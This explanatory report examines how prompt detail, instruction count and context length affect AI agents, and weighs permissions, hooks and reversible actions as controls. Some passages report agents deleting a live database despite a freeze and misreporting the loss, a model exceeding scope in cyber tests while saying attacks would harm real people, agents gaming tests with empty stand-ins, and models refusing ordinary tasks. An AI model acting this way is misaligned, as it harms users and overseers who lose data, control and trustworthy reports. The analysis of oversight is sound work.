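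Asking the user for clarification doesn't always help. In one typical failure in *PersonaCUABench*, the agent asked which year the user meant. The simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the site only had data for 2024.

*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes a June 2026 experiment that corrupted task descriptions in ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, and let agents ask for the missing part. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 62 tasks that it had completed with the full description, and in 59 of them it never asked. In one case, it put something in the wrong box because it lacked the sorting rule.

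Models also differ in how readily they ask questions, and ability alone does not explain the difference. In the experiments by Pu and colleagues, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 81% of attempts at the altered coding tasks, and the share it solved rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of attempts, and the share it solved did not rise.

A sentence or two about the user can change how often a model asks questions. When the prompt said that the user was waiting to answer questions, Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions across 300 attempts at the MCP-Atlas tasks. When it said that the user was very busy and should not be disturbed over minor details, the model asked 124. Being able to ask raised the average progress score by 25.6 points with the first prompt and 16.7 with the second, so telling the model to ask less saves the user's time but lowers the quality of the result.

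### Rules that help one model and hinder another

If long prompts make up for weak judgement, the same rules should help a weaker model and do little for a stronger one, or even hurt it. In October 2025, Khan's *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* tested this on arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, using three prompts. The first contained only the problem. The second added a request to think step by step. The third also required step-by-step work, but told the model to act as a "pure mathematical reasoning engine" and to use no outside common sense.

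| Prompt | GPT-4o mini, 100 problems | GPT-4o, 100 problems | GPT-5, 100 problems | GPT-5, 1,317 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 86% | 88% | 97% | 94.00% |
| Step by step | 91% | 93% | 99% | 96.36% |
| Restrictive rules | 93% | 97% | 97% | 94.00% |

The restrictive rules did best with GPT-4o, but with GPT-5 they did worse than the simpler request. Khan calls this a "prompting inversion." In one example, a problem described a phone as "two times older" than another. GPT-5 normally took this to mean twice as old, but under the ban on common sense it read the phrase pedantically and got the wrong answer.

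The evidence for the inversion is weak. With GPT-4o, the rules led to four more correct answers out of 100, which could easily be chance. The result for GPT-5 is firmer, with 79 errors against 48, but Khan lists the model as a preview from October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5, so it is unclear which model produced the result. One of the case studies is also faulty, because Khan marks GPT-4o wrong for continuing the sequence 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 with 17, although 17 fits the numbers and the rule stated in the problem does not.

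If the numbers are right, stronger models can still benefit from procedure, since asking GPT-5 to think step by step raised its score by more than two points. The ban on common sense is a badly chosen limit, and it probably did more harm because the model followed it closely. Anthropic warns of the same effect when developers reuse old code review prompts with Opus 4.8.

Tests of whether agents benefit from a prescribed procedure have also had mixed results. Pu and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 office tasks with missing information and compared a simple agent with three that followed more elaborate routines, such as making an explicit plan or assessing their own work. The simple agent solved the most tasks overall. But on tasks that agents had always failed without the missing information, the planning and self-assessment agents did better than the simple one when they could ask the user questions.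 The agent that made an explicit plan also asked the most questions, perhaps because planning exposes gaps in the request.

The prompt cuts at Anthropic and Upsun suggest that 2026 models can do without much of the procedural instruction in their old prompts. The experiments support different conclusions about what a more capable model needs, depending on the kind of content.

| Kind of content | Example from the company with the login fault | Does greater capability lower the need? |
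|---|---|---|
| Facts the agent can find or infer | Two systems share a store of passwords | Models often manage without them, but a comparison of weak and strong models is lacking |
| Facts the agent can't find | The hospital contract | No, among five models from late 2025 |
| Goals and limits that most users share | Keep passwords out of the logs | Yes, slightly, though an update can undo it |
| Goals and limits particular to one user | Leave the login page alone | No, among the same five models |
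| Procedure | Reproduce the fault before changing the code | Probably, but a direct test on weak and strong 2026 models is lacking |

### How many instructions a model can follow

Even when every instruction is useful, a model may be unable to follow them all. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, July 2025) tested 20 models on writing a business report that had to contain between 10 and 500 specified words. The best model included 68% of the words when given 500. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 were nearly perfect up to about 150 words and then declined. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily, and GPT-4o fell quickly from the start. Models were most likely to favour words near the top of the list when given around 150 to 200.

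Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI agents, repeated the test in May 2026 in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. It first reproduced the old results with three of the original models. Newer models then scored 100% on a list of 500 words, so the company extended the list to thousands.

| Model | Result on the longer lists |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | About 99% up to 5,000 words, with one dip |
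| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Very good up to 5,000, then often little or no report |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About half of the words at 5,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Omissions from about 750, nearly half missing at 2,000 |

Some failures had little to do with keeping track of instructions. Opus 4.7 often refused to answer because a safety filter reacted to combinations of words on the list, and GPT-5.5 sometimes declined to finish a report that it called impractical. Arize concludes that developers can now write very long skills, but acknowledges that including a word is much simpler than following most instructions.

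Models can follow far fewer instructions at once when the instructions are harder. Vasileva's *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (August 2026) tested 15 models on writing a short text under one to 12 constraints, such as avoiding a certain letter, writing an exact number of paragraphs, or keeping every word below a certain length. An answer passed only if it met every constraint. The table gives the smallest number of constraints at which each model failed more than half the time.

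| Company | Older model | Intermediate model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2: 2 | GPT-5.4 Pro: 3 | GPT-5.5: 7 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 2 | Claude Opus 4.6: 3 | Claude Opus 4.7: 6 |

GPT-5.5 can therefore include thousands of words on request but fails more than half the time when given seven constraints of this kind. One reason is that Arize scored the share of words included, so a model could leave out 50 of 5,000 words and still score 99%, while Vasileva counted only perfect answers. Failures on different constraints were also nearly independent, so the chances of meeting each one multiply, as they do for an agent's guesses on a large task. A model that meets each constraint 90% of the time meets all seven in 48% of answers.

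The other reason is that a model only has to include a required word once, but it has to keep track of an exact sentence count until the end of the text. Compliance with such structural constraints fell twice as fast as compliance with wording constraints. Asking the model to plan first did not help, and having it check its own answer or make five attempts raised the limit by only one or two constraints. Only better compliance with each individual constraint made a large difference.

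*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, July 2026) found a similar limit with Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two Qwen models. Once prompts reached 80 rules, almost none of the models' answers followed every rule, whether the rules were in the system prompt or the user's message and however Eliav formatted them. The models may still have followed most of the rules, since even 95% compliance on each of 80 independent rules would make fewer than 2% of answers perfect.

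Kutomanov proposes a standard measure, the number of simple word-replacement rules that a model can apply with 95% accuracy. For GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, the number is about 37 or 38. Comparable figures for newer models would show how quickly this limit is rising, but Kutomanov has so far measured only GPT-4o mini.

*AGENTIF* (2025) collected instructions from real agent applications, which averaged 1,723 words and about 12 constraints. According to Kutomanov's review, even the best model in that study followed fewer than 30% of these instructions completely. An instruction file with 39 rules, the median in Chakrabarti's collection, may be less demanding than it looks, because many of the rules don't apply to a given task. For example, a rule about commit messages matters only when the agent commits something.

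### Input length alone

A long prompt may also hurt performance when it contains few instructions. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (October 2025) reports tests of five open and closed models on mathematics, coding and question answering. As the input grew, performance fell by 13.9% to 85%, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information and the input was well within the length their makers said they supported. Performance also fell when the relevant information came immediately before the question. Prompting the model to recite that information before solving the problem reduced the loss.

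Newer models are good at recalling facts from long texts. Eliav gave models up to 512,000 tokens of invented facts about a fictional universe and asked them to recall particular ones. Recall stayed near its maximum up to about 64,000 to 128,000 tokens and then fell sharply. Models never invented an answer to any of the 5,760 questions about facts that were missing from the text. Near their limits, they mostly refused to answer. But finding a fact is easier than reasoning with it, so these results don't show that the problem from 2025 has gone away.

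Assuming four characters per token, the latest opening requests that Paixão and colleagues captured are about 7,000 to 31,000 tokens long, well below the length at which recall fell. An agent can pass that length during a long session as its history accumulates, so the length of the session probably matters more than the length of the instructions, at least for recall.

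## What longer instructions mean for handing work to agents

A detailed prompt can improve an agent's work and still waste the user's time, because the user has to write the prompt and check the result. Whether the detail is worth writing depends on the size of the job as well as the model.

### When detail saves time

Let *d* be the time someone would need to do a job themselves, *s* the time to specify it for an agent, *c* the time to check the result, and *p* the chance that the agent succeeds. Suppose that the person catches every failure and then does the job by hand. Delegating always costs *s* + *c*, and in the cases that fail, a share of 1 − *p*, it costs a further *d*. Doing the job by hand from the start costs *d*, so on average

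*time saved = p·d − s − c*

Delegation breaks even when *p·d* equals *s* + *c*. The table applies this rule to invented figures, in minutes.

| Job and model | Prompt | *d* | *c* | *s* | *p* | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour job, weak model | Short | 60 | 10 | 2 | 50% | 18 |
| One-hour job, weak model | Detailed | 60 | 10 | 20 | 90% | 24 |
| One-hour job, strong model | Short | 60 | 10 | 2 | 80% | 36 |
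| One-hour job, strong model | Detailed | 60 | 10 | 20 | 95% | 27 |
| Ten-hour job, strong model | Short | 600 | 60 | 2 | 80% | 418 |
| Ten-hour job, strong model | Detailed | 600 | 60 | 60 | 95% | 450 |

On the one-hour job, the detailed prompt is better for the weak model, but the strong one would probably succeed without the detail, so the short prompt is better for it. On the ten-hour job, detail is worth writing even for the strong model.

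In general, extra detail is worth adding when the increase in *p*, multiplied by *d*, is greater than the extra writing time. For the strong model, detail raises the chance of success by 15 percentage points. On the one-hour job, that is worth nine minutes, less than the 18 extra minutes the detail takes to write. On the ten-hour job, it is worth 90 minutes, more than the 58 extra minutes of writing. A better model should therefore get shorter prompts for the same job, but longer ones if people give it bigger jobs.

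The example probably understates the value of detail on the large job. It assumes that a two-minute prompt works as often on a ten-hour job as on a one-hour job, although a larger job contains more choices the agent could get wrong. If the short prompt worked only half the time, it would save 238 minutes on average, and the detailed prompt would save over three hours more.

In some ways the rule makes delegation look worse than it is. A failed attempt may need only a one-line correction, without anyone having to redo the task by hand. A team can also write its conventions once in an instruction file and use them in hundreds of tasks.

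Detail can also make checking faster, so *s* and *c* are not independent. Bradshaw (2026), in *AI Agent Delegation Is a Checking Problem, Not a Capability Problem*, gives the example of comparing a supplier's price list with a contract. If the agent has to cite a contract clause for every changed price, a person can check the result quickly. But a person can only confirm that a summary of customer feedback is faithful by reading the feedback. If writing the summary takes an hour and checking it takes 50 minutes, even a perfect agent would save at most ten minutes. Bradshaw's examples are hypothetical, but the main conclusion, that delegation is worthwhile when checking takes much less time than doing the work, follows from the rule.

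The rule's most serious omission is errors that nobody catches. Suppose that the check misses one failure in ten, and that each missed failure takes two working days, or 960 minutes, to repair. For the strong model on the one-hour job, the short prompt then saves 18 minutes on average instead of 36, while the detailed prompt saves 22.5 instead of 27. The detailed prompt is now the better choice because it leads to fewer failures, and so fewer missed ones. Undetected mistakes that take a long time to repair can therefore justify a long prompt even when the model is good and the job is small.

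### What developers hand over and what they check

Many developers report making similar judgements. In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of these, 59% said they work without an agent when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 38% said they do so when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task. About half also keep tasks that they want to understand deeply or that let them practise a skill, benefits that the break-even rule doesn't count.

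Other answers suggest that habit matters too. The developers rated how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 activities, such as planning and testing. Differences between developers accounted for about 28% of the variation in these ratings, and differences between activities for only 2%. If developers weighed the benefits and drawbacks of autonomy for each activity, the ratings would probably vary more between activities.

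These are developers' own accounts of what they do. Wu and colleagues recruited the developers through social media and a paid survey site, and don't claim that the sample represents all developers. They discarded nearly two-thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had answered suspiciously fast.

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers use agents for about 40 minutes each on tasks from their own projects, then analyzed 102 discussions on Reddit. They compared what they saw with Sheridan's older framework for people who supervise machines such as autopilots. In that framework, the supervisor makes a plan, then separately translates it into commands. With a coding agent, the plan usually serves as the instruction, because the agent can act on ordinary language. Developers often revised the plan several times, sometimes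 with an agent's help, before letting the work begin.

Developers on Reddit said a good plan let them stop watching the agent. One described agents that could run "for days without interruption", which left time to manage other agents. Their plans often listed what the agent must not start or rewrite and which files it could change, and gave a one-line test of whether the work was finished. Some wrote no plan for very small changes. One developer made an edit by hand if describing it would take longer.

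These accounts support the idea that detailed instructions make larger tasks possible, but they are only testimony. Park and colleagues selected the discussions that were most informative about supervision, and they did not measure whether better plans led to fewer corrections. One developer they observed said that a plan "cannot capture all of my intent". The agent guesses at what the plan leaves out, and the developer discovers the guesses only when reviewing the result.

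That review takes a lot of effort. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said that agents reduced their workload, yet 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Half said they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. The simple break-even rule doesn't account for mistakes in such code.

Developers check an agent's actions even less consistently than its code. Many agents ask for permission before they run a command, open a sensitive file or connect to an outside service. Of the 105 developers who said they carefully review most or all of the code, 64 (61%) often approve at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Wu and colleagues point out that approving familiar, low-risk actions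 quickly can be sensible. However, 21% of developers said they often let agents read secrets or other sensitive files without close review.

Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long each person had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests.

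Companies that deploy agents often supervise them more strictly. In a 2025 survey, Pan and colleagues found that many deployed agents had short system prompts. They also asked how many steps an agent takes before a person intervenes. Of the 60 deployed agents with responses to this question, 68% took at most ten steps and 47% took fewer than five. The sample includes pilots, and the answers are more than a year old.

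A short prompt doesn't necessarily mean that a company has delegated a lot, because much of the control can come from the workflow. Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed used workflows that set the order of the work in advance. One agent that prepares requests for insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews the medical need, then identifies risks. It completes each step on its own but can't change the order.

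### Whether more detail means less delegation

A long prompt can look like a refusal to delegate, since each instruction may settle a decision that the agent would otherwise make. But the detail can also seem to make delegation safe, because few people would hand over months of work with only a one-sentence instruction.

Both descriptions can fit the same prompt. Suppose someone writes a one-line request for a job with ten choices and leaves all of them to the agent, then writes a ten-page specification for a job with 300 choices and settles 60 of them. The person now makes 60 choices instead of none, so the agent's share falls from 100% to 80%, but the number left to the agent rises from 10 to 240.

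Some added sentences even let people delegate more. If the invented company tells its agent about the hospital contract, it could have the agent plan the closure of the old login system. Otherwise, someone would have to approve every step.

Economists have analyzed a similar problem inside companies. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the paper's model, a manager and a subordinate can each investigate a set of possible projects. A manager who has the right to decide but has learned nothing about the projects does best to approve whatever the subordinate proposes, because picking a project blindly could be worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority. The model predicts this will happen often to managers who have too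 much to supervise.

The model also shows when the right to decide is worth keeping. Let *B* be the profit from the manager's favourite project, *E* the chance that the manager learns what the projects are worth, and *e* the same chance for the subordinate. Let *α* be the fraction of *B* that the company earns, on average, from the subordinate's favourite. Leaving aside the cost of investigating, the expected profit is

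*E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B* if the manager has the right to decide, and

*e·α·B + (1 − e)·E·B* if the subordinate does.

The difference between the two is *E·e·(1 − α)·B*, so keeping the right to decide helps only when both people know the projects and prefer different ones. With *e* at 0.9 and *α* at 0.8, a manager gains 3.6% of *B* by keeping that right if informed a fifth of the time, and 14.4% if informed four-fifths of the time.

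A developer who approves an agent's commands without reading them carefully is like the uninformed manager. The developer has the right to refuse any command, but the agent effectively decides. A specification lets the developer use that right in advance, so it should be most useful for choices the developer understands. Instructions about choices the agent understands better may only make the result worse. Upsun, for example, got worse results when it gave one of its agents an ordered list of checks.

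Facts such as the hospital contract instead bring the agent's preferred option closer to the developer's. This corresponds to a higher *α*, so the developer loses less by giving up the decision. Aghion and Tirole treat *α* as fixed, but they note that a manager might raise it by training employees or restricting what they may do.

Two of the model's assumptions fit AI agents poorly. The first is that a human subordinate investigates less when the manager is likely to overrule the result, and avoiding this loss of initiative is the main reason to delegate in the model. A language model may not react to supervision that way. The second is that the subordinate's favourite project always earns the manager something, so blind approval is never a disaster. A command that deletes a database violates that assumption.

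Aghion and Tirole briefly consider a case in which one of the projects would cause a loss. The manager should then approve a proposal only if the subordinate provides evidence that it is not the harmful one. By the same reasoning, an agent that asks for approval should include a preview of what its action will change. Wu and colleagues recommend such previews and found that developers who inspect line-by-line changes to code were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review.

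### Why instructions stay incomplete

No specification covers everything, however long it is. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain this with the economics and law of contracts. They wrote about reward functions, the numerical goals used to train some AI systems, but much of the argument also applies to prompts. People can't foresee every situation, and describing the ones they do foresee takes effort. Some conditions are hard to state unambiguously. People also leave terms open on purpose when they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. A user does much the same by making a short request and refining it after seeing a draft.

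Contracts between people work despite their gaps because the law and shared customs fill them in. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and a vase appears in the way. The worker will walk around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases, because everyone understands that breaking the vase would have consequences. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock it over.

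Today's language models are much better than that robot at recognizing implied terms because they learn from human writing. They still miss some, and the models that Yang and colleagues tested were unreliable on terms that apply only in particular situations.

General good sense also can't settle every case. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that the boxes might contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, and then nobody would care about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred to them. A worker has to know the circumstances to choose well, and so does an agent. This is a reason to fill a specification with facts about the particular job rather than general advice to be careful.

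Adding more measurable targets can make the result worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite economic research on people who have several duties, only some of which are easy to measure. Teachers paid according to test scores, for example, may spend less time on creative problem-solving. The agents that put empty stand-ins into Bun's code similarly put measured targets ahead of unmeasured work. A long list of tests may therefore need a sentence explaining what the tests are for.

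A contract always leaves gaps, so someone needs the right to decide what it doesn't cover. One sentence in a prompt can assign that right: "If these instructions don't cover something, choose the option that is easiest to undo and tell me about it." Someone with more at stake might write "stop and ask" instead. Many developers seem to want the agent to decide some things itself and ask about others. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check in when instructions were ambiguous.

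### Whether written limits hold

Courts can enforce a contract, but a limit that exists only in a prompt holds only if the model follows it. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was testing the agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held information on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, and by the agent's later account, it also had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

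The agent then told Lemkin that the data was impossible to restore, but he recovered it himself. When he asked what had happened, the agent said it had panicked. Its answer is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can produce a plausible but false explanation of its behaviour. Much of the public account comes from Lemkin's posts, although Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said it "should never be possible".

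Masad announced automatic separation of development databases from those customers use, better ways to restore earlier versions, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. All three changes rely on the software around the model, so they would protect a user even if the agent ignored another freeze.

In a more recent case, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organization that tests AI models, reported that models being tested for hacking ability in July took unsanctioned actions against real people who had nothing to do with the tests (AISI, 2026). According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, the model tried to get malicious code into someone else's software. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

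AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters turned off to find out what they are capable of. These conditions are unusual, so the figure of nine in 43 is weak evidence of how often agents exceed their limits in ordinary work.

The follow-up experiments are more relevant to written instructions. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in a simulation. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent problems in models from other companies.

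This suggests that a written limit can fail in two ways even when the model understands the words. A model told not to harm real people may wrongly decide that the people are not real. It may also give the right answer when asked about the limit and then act differently during the task. Clearer wording might reduce the first problem but is less likely to solve the second.

Models follow each instruction less reliably when a prompt contains many of them. A ban on deleting data may be less effective in the middle of a long specification than on its own. Adding a page of instructions to make an agent safer could therefore make it less likely to follow the most important one.

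Like Replit, AISI responded by changing the environment. It improved its monitoring and sandboxing (running an agent in an isolated system), and Anthropic reports that open internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests. AISI says test environments must prevent harm from models "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

### Permissions and reversible actions

An instruction relies on the model to respect a limit, while a permission is a setting that the surrounding software enforces. A third approach is to let the agent act but make sure someone can undo the result. The table compares the three approaches for the invented company.

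| Form of control | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Ask before touching the database" | The model may overlook, misread or disregard it |
| Permission | The agent's account can read the database but not change it | It also blocks useful changes, and doesn't improve the work it allows |
| Reversible action | The agent changes a copy, and the original stays intact | Someone has to notice the mistake, and some actions have no undo |

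Companies already rely heavily on permissions. One team interviewed by Pan and colleagues let its agent investigate faults and write reports for engineers, but not change the live system. Other teams tested an agent's changes in a sandbox before using them. One team gave its agent the same access rights as the person using it. That keeps the agent from doing anything the user couldn't do, but many users can delete important data. Bradshaw considers it risky to give an agent all the permissions of the person who set it up, and recommends specifying in advance what it can read and change.

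Developers can also attach hooks, small programs that the harness runs automatically at fixed points, such as after every edit. In one of the Reddit discussions that Park and colleagues analyzed, a developer explained that a model can give written guidance less weight as its context fills up, whereas "a hook is code; it fires every time". One hook ran the most relevant test after each edit, so the agent learned immediately if it had broken something. Not every hook enforces a rule, though, and another only reminded the agent to read certain documentation first, which guaranteed that the reminder appeared but not that the agent would follow it.

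Permissions can't replace most of what people write in a prompt. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, the most common reasons for interrupting an agent were that it had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than requested (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Software can block changes to the login page, but it can't easily detect that an agent has solved the wrong problem. Users still have to explain their goals in words, and they need enforced limits mainly for the rarer actions that could do serious damage.

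A request for approval relies on human judgement, so it protects the user only if someone reads it. In the same survey, 63% of developers required approval or a warning before risky actions, yet 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy did not compensate with more safeguards either. Wu and colleagues tested 110 combinations of an activity and a safeguard and found no significant relationship between autonomy and safeguard use in any of them.

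The researchers asked what would make developers grant more autonomy. In 66% of the 175 usable answers, developers asked for more reliable work. In 59%, they asked for at least one of three other things: limits on what the agent can do, a clear view of what it is doing, or a way to reverse its mistakes. One respondent wanted autonomy that was "bounded, observable and reversible". Longer instructions don't directly provide any of these three things, although a specification can require the agent to keep a record of its actions.

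When an agent's actions are reversible, the user can check them afterward instead of approving each one in advance. Aghion and Tirole call a similar arrangement contingent delegation. A subordinate can start a project without approval, and the manager can stop it later at some loss. The manager intervenes only when letting the project continue would cause a greater loss than stopping it. If an agent's actions are easy to undo, the user can correct small mistakes as well as large ones.

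A long prompt can also be unnecessary when mistakes are easy to undo. For the strong model on the one-hour job, the detailed prompt was the better choice when each missed failure took two days to repair. If a backup reduces the repair to one hour, the short prompt is better again, because it saves 36 minutes on average and the detailed one saves 27. A backup can't undo a payment or an email that the agent has already sent, so for those the user needs a permission that blocks the action, or a person who reads the request before approving it.
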